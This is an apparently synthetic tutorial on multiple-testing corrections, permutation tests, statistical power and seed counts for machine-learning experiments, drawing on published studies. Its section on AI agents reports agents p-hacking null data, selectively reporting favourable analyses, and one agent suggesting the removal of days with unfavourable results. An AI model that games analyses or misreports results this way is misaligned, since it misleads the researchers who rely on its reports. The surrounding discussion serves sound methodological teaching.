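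The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. For m tests and a target rate of 0.05, it finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most 0.05k/m. That result and all those with smaller p-values are declared significant, including any that missed their own thresholds. The procedure controls the rate when the tests are independent or have common forms of positive dependence. For arbitrary dependence, a stricter version by Benjamini and Yekutieli divides every threshold by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, which is about 3.6 for 20 tests.

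An invented set of five p-values separates the three procedures:

| p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| 0.019 | 0.010 | 0.0167 | 0.030 |
| 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| 0.200 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Number significant | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Benjamini–Hochberg finds more relationships than methods that control the family-wise error rate because its guarantee is weaker. It allows a few false positives in a long list of findings, as long as their expected share, the false discovery rate, is small. When no relationship is real, every significant result is a false positive, so the false discovery rate equals the family-wise error rate.

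None of these three procedures makes use of the dependence between predictors. A permutation test on the largest |r| does:

1. Compute r for every predictor.
2. Shuffle the errors among the runs, using the same shuffle for all predictors.
3. Recompute every correlation and record the largest in absolute value.
4. Repeat for all possible orders, or for several thousand random ones.
5. For each original correlation, take as its corrected p-value the share of orders whose largest |r| is at least as strong.

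This method controls the family-wise error rate if the useless predictors, taken together, are unrelated to error. The shuffling keeps each run's predictor values together, which preserves the relationships between predictors. If 20 predictors are all copies of one, they get the same p-value as a single test, but if they are independent, the method gains almost nothing over Bonferroni.

The corrected p-value of a perfect rank correlation over five runs depends on how differently the 20 predictors rank the runs. If all 20 rank them the same way, only two of the 120 possible orders of the errors give a perfect correlation, the predictors' order and its reverse, so p = 2/120, or 0.017. If the predictors rank the runs in 20 different ways, and no ranking is the reverse of another, 40 of the 120 orders match some predictor perfectly or in reverse, so p = 40/120, or 0.33.

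### Twelve correlations from fifty radar classifiers

Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, asked whether a network's familiarity with a set of images predicts its accuracy on them. They trained 50 classifiers on simulated radar images of vehicles with added noise. The classifiers differed in their random initial weights, so the correlation is across seeds.

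They measured familiarity in the network's latent space, here the output of its last hidden layer. For each test image, they computed the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour among a set of reference images. An image counts as an outlier if that distance exceeds a threshold that 99 per cent of the reference images fall below. They then correlated the percentage of inliers with accuracy over the 50 models, for four sets of test images and three values of k. Each cell gives Pearson r, with the p-value in brackets.

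| Test images | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with noise | −0.13 (0.36) | −0.22 (0.12) | −0.16 (0.27) |
| Simulated, without noise | 0.26 (0.07) | 0.26 (0.07) | 0.26 (0.07) |
| Measured, low radar angle | 0.36 (0.01) | 0.30 (0.03) | 0.33 (0.02) |
| Measured, high radar angle | 0.02 (0.90) | −0.08 (0.57) | 0.06 (0.70) |

Without correction, three of the twelve correlations are significant, all on the measured images from a low angle. If all twelve count as separate tests, none survives:

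- Bonferroni's threshold is 0.05/12 = 0.0042. The smallest p-value is 0.01, or 0.12 after multiplying by 12.
- Holm starts with the same threshold and stops there.
- The first three Benjamini–Hochberg thresholds are 0.0042, 0.0083 and 0.0125, and the p-values are 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. The later ones miss by more.

If the study had used only k = 1, it would have had four tests and a Bonferroni threshold of 0.0125. The p-value of 0.01 would pass under all three procedures. With only k = 10 or only k = 100, the smallest p-values would be 0.03 and 0.02 respectively, and no test would pass.

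Multiplying the p-value by 12 is too harsh because it counts three nearly identical settings of k as separate tests. They use the same models, images and accuracies, and differ only in which neighbour supplies the distance. For the four models whose outlier percentages the paper lists, the figures for k = 1 and k = 10 on the low-angle images differ by less than four points. But multiplying by four is a little lenient if k = 1 was not the choice from the start, because a researcher free to report whichever k worked would have had somewhat more than four chances. The corrected p-value probably lies between 0.04 and 0.12, unless heavy overlap between the four image sets makes it lower. It is below 0.05 only if the twelve tests amount to fewer than five independent ones.

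A permutation test would settle this without guessing that number. The researcher would randomly shuffle the accuracies among the models, keeping each model's four together, then recompute all twelve correlations and record the largest.

The answer hardly affects Rainey and colleagues' argument. Their main claim is that outlier detection is a poor proxy for accuracy, and they do not present the significant correlation as a discovery. They report all twelve results in the appendix and note that only the low-angle measured images gave a significant one. They justify using k = 1 in the main text by noting that the outlier percentages varied little with k, a reason unrelated to the correlations.

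Their best evidence, which does not depend on significance, comes from simulated images without noise. The four models they examined closely marked 48 to 92 per cent of these images as outliers, yet classified 91 to 99 per cent of them correctly. Even if the correlation of 0.36 is real, it accounts for only 13 per cent of the variance in accuracy between models. Its uncorrected 95 per cent interval runs from 0.09 to 0.58. The non-significant results are weaker evidence for the claim than they may appear. For the correlation of 0.02, the interval is −0.26 to 0.30, which rules out a strong relationship but not a modest one.

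### Choices made after seeing the data

A reader can count the tests from Rainey and colleagues' table. Often, though, a researcher runs only one test but would have run a different one if the data had looked different. For example, the researcher might leave out a training run because it failed, switch from Pearson to Spearman because the scatter plot curves, and average the last three checkpoints because the final one looks noisy. Each choice is defensible, but three such two-way choices allow eight analyses, and the data influenced which one the researcher ran. Statisticians call this the garden of forking paths. It can happen without any intention to mislead, and no formula can correct for it because the number of tests, m, is unknown.

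In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) tested whether language models show anchoring, the tendency of an arbitrary number to pull a later estimate towards it. Vaccaro varied the model family, the prompt, the question, the treatment of outliers and other details, which gave 2,430 versions of the experiment. The measured effect ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. A researcher could have picked three models that all showed anchoring and presented their agreement as a robustness check. These experiments tested finished models, but training involves at least as many choices. One is how to define the predictor, as when a researcher tunes a sharpness measure by its correlation with error.

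Seeds offer another hidden choice. Bao and Bindschaedler (2025), in *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning*, simulated "seed hacking", the practice of reporting only favourable seeds. Their subject is private training, which adds random noise to each update so that a model reveals little about any one training example. They fine-tuned an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 500 seeds at each of four privacy levels, and with another 500 seeds without privacy. For each setting, they then repeated the following steps 1,000 times:

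1. Draw ten runs at random and keep the best three as the results of a "new method".
2. Draw three runs at random as the baseline.
3. Test whether the new method is better.

All the runs came from the same method, so every win was false. A paired t-test at the 5 per cent level found a difference in 141 to 191 of the 1,000 comparisons, depending on the setting. Without biased selection, it would have found about 50 at most. An informal rule common in machine learning declares a win when the new method's mean minus its standard deviation exceeds the baseline's mean plus its standard deviation. This rule gave 345 to 402 false wins.

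Both tests had the fewest false wins without privacy. Bao and Bindschaedler conclude that the extra randomness of private training creates more room for seed hacking. It does allow larger fake improvements, but a larger spread alone cannot explain the extra wins, because multiplying every gap between accuracies by ten would not change either test's result. The shape of the distribution is a likelier explanation. Without privacy, the mean accuracy was 98.32 per cent and the best of 500 runs reached 98.33, so the best three of ten could hardly stand out.

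Selecting seeds can inflate a correlation even more. Ten runs contain 252 sets of five. If the predictor and the error are unrelated, each set has a 5 per cent chance of a significant correlation, so on average 12.6 sets are significant. A researcher could dishonestly pick one of these to report, or carelessly arrive at one by excluding "unstable" runs after looking at the plot.

### Should exploratory work be corrected?

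Many researchers would object to correcting for multiple tests in an exploratory study, partly because the correction can discard real findings. With five runs, a predictor whose true correlation with error is 0.9 passes an uncorrected test about 67 per cent of the time. A Bonferroni correction for 20 candidate predictors lowers that to about 11 per cent. A researcher looking for ideas may reasonably prefer following up a few useless predictors to discarding an excellent one.

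Another objection is that the choice of which tests to correct for is arbitrary. The evidence that weight norm predicts error seems to be the same whether or not the researcher also tested sharpness. If the sharpness test counts, it is unclear why tests from last year's experiments or from other laboratories do not.

A correction for multiple tests accounts for how a result was selected. The data on weight norm are the same however many other predictors were tested, but a reader who hears about weight norm only because it beat 19 others has seen the best of 20 results. The correction should therefore cover all the results from which the researcher picked the claim. If the abstract names the strongest of 20 correlations, the number of tests, m, is 20. If a paper reports all 20 and highlights none, readers can apply whichever correction suits their purpose.

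The first objection is stronger, but it supports separating exploration from confirmation more than it supports making uncorrected claims. The researcher can explore freely, report how many relationships were tested, describe the promising ones as hypotheses, and then test one of them, specified in advance, on fresh seeds. That last test needs no correction for the earlier search. Similarly, under Vaccaro's proposed preregistration template, researchers label each analysis as confirmatory or exploratory and disclose how many versions they tried in pilot work. Benjamini–Hochberg is a good compromise for the exploratory stage because it limits the expected share of false positives among the candidates it selects.

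The objections do not justify presenting an uncorrected p-value from a search as if it came from a single planned test. The strongest of 20 measured correlations will also tend to overestimate the true correlation, even if it is labeled "exploratory."

### When AI agents run the analyses

Each analysis used to take hours of work, which limited how many a researcher tried. AI agents that write and run code have largely removed that limit. In Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, an agent fitted 100 statistical models to a data set in about 15 minutes for $1.68. Most of the evidence on how trying many analyses affects false positives comes from simulated trials, economics, social surveys and product tests, where each observation is a person, a country or a month instead of a training run.

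Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, simulated trials of an employment programme with 2,000 participants and no effect on any outcome. They asked agents for one "compelling, defensible finding". Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54 per cent of the time, GPT-6.1 Sol 88 per cent and GPT-6 Luna 98 per cent. By the formula at the start of this section, reporting the best of about 15, 41 and 76 independent tests would give the same rates.

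The agents sometimes corrected for multiple testing on their own. Gunsilius and colleagues found that this did not solve the problem, because the agents chose which tests to correct for after looking at the data. Holm's guarantee, for example, assumes that the set of tests does not depend on the results.

Their remedy relies on an agent being able, unlike a person, to start again with no memory of its earlier work. They reran Luna on many random subsamples of the data and measured how much more often it chose the same analysis when the result looked favourable. Correcting the p-value for this tendency lowered the false-positive rate from 98 to 5.1 per cent, and from 97 to 5.9 per cent on data from three published studies with fake treatments. The corrected test was less powerful than one planned in advance, detecting a moderate real effect of the programme 49.5 per cent of the time, compared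 with 78.8 per cent. The method also needs subsamples large enough to analyse. Each subsample in the study was a tenth of the data, which would be less than one observation in an experiment with five training runs.

The size of the problem depends on how much freedom the agent has. *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used commercial and other databases to build randomised experiments with no real effect. The agents could change only how the analysis adjusted for background information, not which outcome it tested. The false-positive rate rose from 7.5 per cent for the agents' first analyses to 11.1 per cent after ten rounds of search on the same outcomes. It was 6.8 per cent when the agents had to commit to an analysis of each batch of data before seeing its outcomes.

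Instructions also affect the false-positive rate. Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, gave four agents simulated monthly stock returns and eight possible predictors. In 110 data sets where nothing predicted returns, the agents reported a successful forecast 16 to 44 per cent of the time. A conventional test with Holm's correction gave a false positive in 8 per cent of the same data sets. Liu then told three of the agents to report success only if the result would be significant at the 5 per cent level after accounting for every model they had tried. Their false-positive rates fell to 0 to 3 per cent.

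They also missed many more real predictors. In data sets with a weak but real signal, detection fell from 74 to 45 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and from 59 to 6 per cent for GPT-6.1 Sol. The instruction did not specify which correction to use, and Sol in particular seems to have been far stricter than necessary, since a conventional test with a false-positive rate of only 1 per cent would have detected about 25 per cent of these signals. Naming the exact test is therefore probably better than asking an agent to be careful.

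A final report may not show that its result was chosen from many analyses. Miao and colleagues gave agents opposing beliefs about a question, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, and told them all to analyse the same data rigorously. Each agent fitted 100 models and chose one to report. Agents with opposing beliefs tended to reach opposing conclusions, even after the researchers shuffled the immigration figures so that no real relationship remained. An AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 86 per cent of the reports.

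This result may not generalize. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), two agents analysed the same immigration question, and a prior belief in the prompt changed their methods but not their overall estimates or verdicts. The results may differ because Miao and colleagues required a long search before the agents chose what to report.

People also use agents to search for significant results on purpose. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that helps Meta employees analyse tests of product changes. One employee asked it, "Is there any 7-day period where [treatment group] is stat-sig?" In some sessions, the agent itself suggested removing days with unfavourable results. Meta now audits completed sessions for such requests. Its rule resembles the compromise on exploratory work. Employees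 may look anywhere when debugging, but they should base a launch decision on measures and a duration chosen before the experiment.

Evidence from machine-learning experiments is thinner. *The Implementation Lottery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that write code to improve a classifier. The agents made 3,048 attempts to implement given ideas on 31 tabular-data tasks. In a follow-up on 18 of these tasks, the researchers selected the program with the best development score from the most promising idea. They then used other data to compare it with new programs that implemented the same idea.

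The selected programs scored higher than the fresh ones by 0.38 accuracy points under one way of running the agents (95 per cent interval 0.08 to 0.82) and by 0.45 under another (0.05 to 1.12). Both estimates are uncertain, and a few tasks contribute much of the average, but they suggest that part of the apparent benefit of an idea came from a lucky implementation. The development scores were further inflated. The total drop from the selected program's development score to the average fresh program's final score was 0.61 and 1.12 points respectively, although some of this may come from a change in the amount of training data.

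None of these experiments had an agent correlate a predictor with error across training runs, so the false-positive rates above are not estimates for that task. The mechanism would be the same, though, and an agent could try many layers, checkpoints and coefficients. Outsiders often couldn't count the attempts. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 working systems, most of them for AI research. The code was public for 83 per cent of the systems, but the seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run were public for only 38 per cent.

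*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) points out that AI agents make it practical to run many defensible analyses of a question and publish the whole range of results. An agent can also log every test automatically, which few people do by hand. A complete log gives the number of tests, m, and allows a permutation test to cover every correlation the agent computed.

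## What three, five, ten or thirty runs can establish

Even with independent runs and a single planned test, the number of runs limits what an experiment can show. A test's power is the probability that it detects a relationship of a given strength. If the true correlation between a predictor and the error is 0.5, a test on five runs has a power of 13 per cent. About seven in eight such experiments would miss the relationship, and the rest would greatly overstate its strength.

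### The number of runs a correlation needs

The required number of runs follows from Fisher's z scale, where a true correlation ρ becomes atanh ρ and the standard error is 1/√(n − 3). A result is significant at the 5 per cent level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. In a normal distribution, 80 per cent of values lie above the point 0.84 standard deviations below the mean. For 80 per cent power, the usual target, atanh ρ must therefore be 1.96 + 0.84 standard errors from zero, which gives

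n ≈ ( (1.96 + 0.84) / atanh ρ )² + 3

Detecting a true correlation with 80 per cent power in a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level takes about 85 runs if the correlation is 0.3, 29 if it is 0.5, 14 if it is 0.7 and 7 if it is 0.9. For 90 per cent power, the normal quantile in the sample-size formula rises from 0.84 to 1.28, and a correlation of 0.5 needs 38 runs.

The formula is an approximation. The exact distribution of r for normal data gives the following power for a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level:

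| Runs | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.7 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 7% | 9% | 16% |
| 5 | 7% | 13% | 27% | 67% |
| 10 | 13% | 33% | 68% | 98% |
| 30 | 37% | 83% | over 99% | over 99% |

Three runs are nearly useless for testing a correlation. Even if the true correlation is 0.9, the test reaches significance only 16 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent if there is no correlation. With ten runs, the test will almost always detect a near-perfect predictor but will miss a moderate one two times in three.

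The ρ in the table is a predictor's correlation with the measured error. Noise weakens this correlation, so even a good predictor of real quality may fall in the left-hand columns. Testing several predictors also increases the number of runs needed. With a Bonferroni correction for 20 predictors, the critical value rises from 1.96 to 3.02, and detecting a true correlation of 0.7 takes 23 runs instead of 14.

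Detecting a relationship is also easier than measuring its strength. A correlation of 0.7 over ten runs has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.13 to 0.92. For a correlation of 0.5 over thirty runs, the interval is 0.17 to 0.73, so the predictor might account for anywhere from 3 to 53 per cent of the variance in error.

### Seed counts for comparing two methods

Most published advice on seed counts is about testing whether one training method beats another, but the statistics are nearly the same as for testing a correlation. The standard two-group t test is identical to a correlation test whose predictor takes only two values, such as 0 for the old method and 1 for the new. With equally many runs of each method, a gap of one standard deviation between the methods' means corresponds to a true correlation of 0.45.

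For a gap of Δ and a standard deviation of σ between seeds, the number of runs per method is approximately

n ≈ 2 × ( (1.96 + 0.84) × σ / Δ )²

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models by reinforcement learning, applies this formula to a measured standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 seeds per method, a 3-point gain takes 44, and a 2-point gain takes 99. Halving the gain quadruples the number of seeds required. Many published gains in this field are around 2 points.

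Researchers who train game-playing and walking agents ran into the problem early because their results vary so much between seeds. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) split ten runs of one configuration into two groups of five and found a difference between the groups with p = 0.0016. The test was averaged over the whole training curve, so the p-value is hard to interpret, but the two average curves looked as if they came from different algorithms.

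In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) compared an algorithm with itself, using five seeds for each group, and found p = 0.031. One such result proves little, since a valid test should give p below 0.05 one time in twenty when there is no real difference. To estimate the false positive rate, they took 42 runs of one algorithm and repeatedly compared two groups drawn at random. Welch's t test, which allows the two groups to have different spreads, gave slightly more than 5 per cent false positives with small groups. A bootstrap interval gave around 10 per cent.

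In another of their examples, where the difference was probably real, two versions of an algorithm averaged 3,523 and 4,905 over five seeds each (p = 0.10). If the true gap was as large as the observed one, a test with five seeds per version would miss it 51 per cent of the time, and a test with ten would miss it 19 per cent of the time. With ten seeds each, the p-value was 0.0037.

This plan worked, but it depended on the small pilot's estimates of the gap and the standard deviation. Pilots that look promising enough to follow up tend to overestimate the gap, so it is safer to plan for the smallest gap that would matter. The standard deviation estimated from five runs is 6 per cent too low on average, and it can easily be 40 per cent too low. In an example from Colas and colleagues, an error of that size reduces the planned number of seeds from 17 to 7, which would leave the real power a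 little under one half.

Their remedy is a pilot of at least 20 seeds, which is more than most complete experiments contain. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, by Dmytro Knopov and Nadiya Shvai, describes a less demanding remedy, which is to use an upper confidence bound for the pilot's variance in the formula instead of the estimate. In their experiments, this substantially reduced the number of studies that turned out too small.

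Planning a correlation test doesn't require an estimate of the standard deviation, because r does not depend on scale. It does require a guess at ρ, and a pilot is even less useful for that than for estimating a standard deviation. If five pilot runs give a correlation of 0.7, the 95% confidence interval for ρ runs from −0.48 to 0.98, so the main experiment might need a handful of runs or thousands. The researcher should decide how weak a correlation would still be useful and plan enough runs to detect it.

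### Why significant results from few runs exaggerate

With five runs, a correlation must be at least 0.878 in size to be significant. If the true correlation is 0.5, every significant positive result is at least 75% too high, and the average one is 0.93, nearly twice the true value.

The statisticians Andrew Gelman and John Carlin called this a type M error, for magnitude, and called a significant result with the wrong sign a type S error. With five runs and a true correlation of 0.5, about 3 per cent of significant results have the wrong sign. The share rises to 27 per cent with three runs and a true correlation of 0.3, so a significant result there is weak evidence even of the correlation's direction.

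These errors arise even when the measurements are good and the reporting is honest, because the significance threshold discards the more accurate estimates. If papers report only significant correlations from five-run experiments, all the published coefficients will be close to 0.9 or above, whether the true values are 0.3 or 0.8. A reader who averages them will get the same overestimate and be more confident in it. With thirty runs the threshold is 0.361, and significant estimates of a true correlation of 0.5 are on average only slightly too high.

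Low power also increases the share of significant results that are false. Suppose, as in the earlier example of 100 candidate predictors, that one in ten is real, with a true correlation of 0.5. With five runs per predictor, between 20 and 25 per cent of the significant results are real. With thirty runs, about 65 per cent are.

### How often a significant result replicates

An exact replication has the same number of runs as the original and the same true correlation, so it has the same power. If that correlation is 0.5 and both experiments have five runs, the replication will be significant 13 per cent of the time, however small the original p-value was.

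In practice nobody knows the true correlation, but the original p-value gives some indication of it. If the true correlation equals an observed correlation that gave p = 0.05, half of all replications will fall short of significance. Berrar (2024), in *Estimating the Replication Probability of Significant Classification Benchmark Experiments*, derived formulas for the chance of replication when two classifiers are compared over many data sets or over the folds of a cross-validation, and checked them by simulation. A p-value just below 0.05 predicted replication barely better than a coin flip. With p = 0.01, the chance of replication was about 75 per cent, and a 95 per cent chance would require a significance threshold of 0.003 or lower.

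Those figures may be too high for correlations across runs. The normal approximation used above gives 73 per cent for p = 0.01, close to Berrar's figure, but only 84 per cent for p = 0.003, and it doesn't reach 95 per cent until p is about 0.0003. All of these calculations also assume that the true correlation is as strong as the observed one, but with few runs a significant result usually overstates the true strength.

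When psychologists tried to replicate earlier studies, they succeeded 74 per cent of the time if the original main effect had a p-value of 0.005 or less, and 28 per cent of the time if the p-value was between 0.005 and 0.05. Selective publication in psychology contributes to that gap, so the rates may not carry over to machine learning.

The pattern has a simple mathematical basis, though. When a study has 80 per cent power, only about a quarter of its significant p-values should fall between 0.01 and 0.05. If a paper reports six significant correlations and five of them are in that range, the experiments probably had low power, or the researchers ran more analyses than they reported. (Six tests on the same runs are weaker evidence of this than six separate experiments, since their p-values tend to move together.)

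### What a non-significant result leaves open

People often wrongly conclude from a non-significant correlation across a few runs that the predictor does not matter. The confidence interval shows which true correlations the data can exclude. If the observed correlation is exactly zero, the 95 per cent interval extends to ±0.88 with five runs, ±0.63 with ten and ±0.36 with thirty. An observed correlation of zero across ten runs is therefore compatible with a true correlation of 0.6, which would make the predictor quite useful.

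*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (Jittham, 2026) handles such a result unusually well. The study asked six language models whether hotel reviews were genuine, then told them they were wrong. It tested whether models that tend to call everything genuine are less likely to abandon a correct answer, since they have less room to move in that direction. The correlation was −0.16 (p = 0.77), with an interval from about −0.85 to 0.70. The appendix states that detecting a correlation of 0.5 would need about 29 models and calls the result inconclusive, "not evidence against the ceiling effect".

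The published figures support that caution. Removing one model, GPT-4.1, changes the correlation from −0.16 to +0.54. The paper suggests that future work use at least 15 to 20 models, but this is less consistent with its own calculation, because a test with that many models would have only about 50 to 64 per cent power to detect a true correlation of 0.5.

*STAMP* (Mahbub and Biswas, 2026) used more data and also reported its statistical power. Its predictor measures how much more alike a classifier's outputs are for two related images, such as X-rays of the same patient, than for two random ones. The paper correlates this measure with performance on images from other sources, across 44 classifiers of chest X-rays and 27 of everyday images. It estimates its power to detect a true rank correlation of at least 0.7 as above 0.997 for the X-ray classifiers and above 0.966 for the everyday-image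 classifiers.

Most of the correlations were far above 0.7. Over the 44 X-ray models, the correlation on one data set was 0.855, with an interval from 0.72 to 0.92. Forty-four models are enough to detect relationships this strong, but too few to detect weak ones reliably. On a pneumonia data set the correlation was 0.311 (p = 0.044), and a test with 44 models has only about a 50% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3.

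Mahbub and Biswas write that their high power rules out "under-powered false positives". High power makes it more likely that a given significant result is real, but a useless predictor still has a 5 per cent chance of coming out significant. Their models also include several sizes of the same architecture, such as five ResNets among the X-ray models. If models with the same architecture behave alike, the effective number of models is below 44, and the power is lower than 44 independent models would give.

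### Showing that a difference is negligible

Researchers sometimes want to show that an effect is absent, for example that a cheaper training method is as good as an expensive one. An equivalence test does this by reversing the null hypothesis. The researcher chooses a margin δ, the largest difference that would not matter in practice. The null hypothesis is that the methods differ by δ or more, and the researcher must reject it with two one-sided tests, one for each direction. This is equivalent to checking whether the whole 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference lies between −δ and +δ.

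The paper by Knopov and Shvai began with a failed attempt to show equivalence. Knopov had compared two ways of training a model to recognise unfamiliar images, using AUROC, a score that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation of familiar from unfamiliar images. The two methods' scores differed by less than 0.006, within the chosen margin of 0.01, but with only two runs per method, the equivalence test gave p = 0.33.

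In a simulation with the same variance, the experiment's two runs per method were enough to show equivalence only about 3 per cent of the time. Reaching 80 per cent takes 12 runs per method, even if the methods are exactly equal. So the failure to show equivalence was not evidence of a difference either.

The same approach works for a correlation, but it needs many runs. Showing that ρ lies between −0.3 and 0.3, with 80 per cent power when ρ is really zero, takes about 93. Ten or thirty runs cannot establish that a predictor is unrelated to error. At best they can show that it is not a strong predictor, which is often enough reason to drop it.

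### When few runs are enough

Many researchers still train each model once or three times, partly because repeated runs take so much compute. Training one model with 1.6 billion parameters for *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) took 1,536 GPU-hours, or about two days on 32 GPUs. Fourteen such runs, enough to detect a correlation of 0.7, would take a month on the same hardware. Requiring that many would rule out most pretraining research outside the largest companies, and the money might be better spent on testing the idea at another scale.

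A few runs can be enough if the effect is much larger than the differences between seeds. With five runs per method, a t test has 80 per cent power to detect a gap of about two standard deviations, and with three runs the gap must be about three standard deviations for the same power. Some improvements are that large, but when the evidence is weak, the cost of more runs does not make it stronger.

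This argument helps with comparisons between methods or configurations, but not with a correlation across seeds, because the predictor then has to explain the differences between seeds.

Consistent signs are weaker evidence. As with correlations within runs, a two-sided sign test needs at least six independent comparisons to reach significance, even if the method helps in all of them. If it helps in three out of three, the p-value is 0.25. The sign test ignores the size of the gains, so it greatly understates the evidence from three large and nearly equal gains.

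In a recent study, Gao and colleagues put each document's web address before its text during most of pretraining. Average accuracy over ten tasks rose from 55.7 to 56.7 per cent, with one run per method. They argued that the variance was low, citing a standard deviation of 0.1 points across three versions of the baseline.

Those three versions shared the first 90 per cent of training and differed only in the data for the last 10 per cent, so they were not independent runs. The 0.1 therefore leaves out any effect of the initial weights and of most of the data order. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* trained each of its three baselines from the start, and their standard deviation was about 0.25 points on a similar average. On OpenBookQA, which both studies used, the standard deviation was 0.2 points for the partial reruns and 1.0 for the full ones. The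 models and scoring differ, so the comparison is rough.

The gain of 1.0 points probably still holds after this correction. If single runs vary by 0.25 points, the difference between two of them varies by about 0.35, and 1.0 is nearly three times that. The method also raised the average at three other model sizes and on two other training collections, which is better evidence. With the original, all six comparisons have the same sign (p = 0.031). But they all use the same ten tasks, so they cannot show that the benefit extends to other tasks.

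*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* also ran most of its configurations once. Its subject is a short warm-up on artificial sequences, such as nested brackets, before ordinary pretraining. The researchers repeated one configuration with three seeds, and the warm-up had the following effects:

| Outcome | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean and 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
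| Average over ten tasks (points) | +1.9 | +1.9 | +1.7 | 1.8 (1.5 to 2.1) |
| Grammar test (points) | −0.3 | +0.1 | +0.9 | 0.2 (−1.3 to 1.8) |

Three seeds are plenty to establish the gain in the ten-task average. The gain is about 16 times its standard deviation between seeds, and a t test on the three values gives p = 0.001. Later gains were hardly smaller than the original one, even though the researchers had chosen this configuration partly because it showed the largest gain at its model size, which would normally make later gains smaller.

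On the grammar test, the same three seeds establish very little, because the interval runs from a loss of 1.3 points to a gain of 1.8. The paper appropriately reports "no consistent evidence" of a grammatical benefit, and its evidence for this comes mostly from the many other configurations. Concluding from these seeds alone that the warm-up leaves grammar unchanged would repeat the mistake of treating a non-significant result as evidence of no effect.

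The same set of runs can therefore be enough for one outcome but not for another, and a single run cannot show which case applies. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *Phantom Gains*, an audit of methods by which a language model learns mathematics from its own answers. One method, STaR, trains the model on those of its answers that match the answer key. Another, majority-vote training, uses no key and trains the model on the answers that most of its attempts agree on.

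With the first seed, majority-vote training raised accuracy by 4.0 points. It also seemed to make the model lose fewer problems than STaR did for each one gained. With the next two seeds, majority-vote training lowered accuracy by 2.8 and 1.0 points, and the comparison with STaR reversed. STaR raised accuracy by 5.6 to 6.9 points with every seed.

The same thing happened on harder competition problems, where majority-vote training changed accuracy by +3.3, −1.5 and +0.7 points. Training on a stronger model's answers raised it by 13.0, 14.7 and 15.8 points. Three seeds are enough to show that the stronger model's answers help, with an interval from about 11 to 18 points. For majority-vote training the interval is about −5 to 7 points, so it might help, hurt or do neither. Detecting an average change of 2 points would take around 26 seeds if the standard deviation is 3.5 points, as estimated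 on the first benchmark, but that estimate comes from three seeds and may be far off.

Xu and colleagues recommend at least three training seeds. That is a reasonable minimum for discovering that results are unstable, and in this case it prevented a false conclusion. But when the seeds disagree, three are far too few to estimate the average effect. A researcher who can run each configuration only once must estimate the spread from other runs, such as full reruns of a smaller model or of one representative configuration, and assume that the unrepeated runs have a similar spread.

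## Correlations across hyperparameter settings

Researchers can get hundreds or thousands of data points by training one model at each of many hyperparameter settings, such as different learning rates, batch sizes and strengths of weight decay (a penalty that shrinks the weights). The errors of these models usually differ far more than the errors of models that differ only in their random seed, so test-set noise matters less. But the learning rate, for example, can be a confounder, a common cause that makes the predictor and the error correlate even if neither affects the other.

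### A correlation that reverses

In an invented example, a researcher trains nine models, one for each combination of three learning rates and three weight decay strengths. Each cell gives the model's weight norm and test error.

| Learning rate | Strong decay | Medium decay | Weak decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1, 5.2% | 2, 5.1% | 3, 5.0% |
| 0.03 | 4, 6.2% | 5, 6.1% | 6, 6.0% |
| 0.1 | 7, 7.2% | 8, 7.1% | 9, 7.0% |

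The Pearson correlation between weight norm and error is 0.91 over all nine models (p = 0.0006), but exactly −1 within each learning rate. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. A researcher who used the overall correlation to choose among the three models at any one learning rate would pick the one with the smallest norm, which has the highest error.

Running more seeds would not help. With 100 runs of each configuration, both correlations would stay about the same, and the misleading one would have a p-value near zero.

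### Changing one hyperparameter at a time

Researchers looking for measures that predict generalisation have had to deal with this problem. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) chose seven hyperparameters, gave each three values and trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 for all 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations. With repeats and a second data set, they trained more than 10,000 models in total. They compared over 40 measures with the generalisation gap, here the test error minus the training error.

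They removed two confounders in advance. They stopped training when the training loss reached about 0.01, because after a fixed number of epochs some models would have fitted the data more closely than others, and training loss alone could then have predicted the generalisation gap. They also left out data augmentation, which improves generalisation and makes the training data harder to fit. If augmentation had varied between runs, a measure that reflected training loss could have seemed to predict generalisation only because augmentation affected both.

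The seven hyperparameters can still confound the comparison. Jiang and colleagues imagined a measure that ranks networks by depth and orders networks of equal depth at random. In their sweep, it would have a Kendall τ of 0.362 with the gap. To penalise such measures, they proposed an averaged τ:

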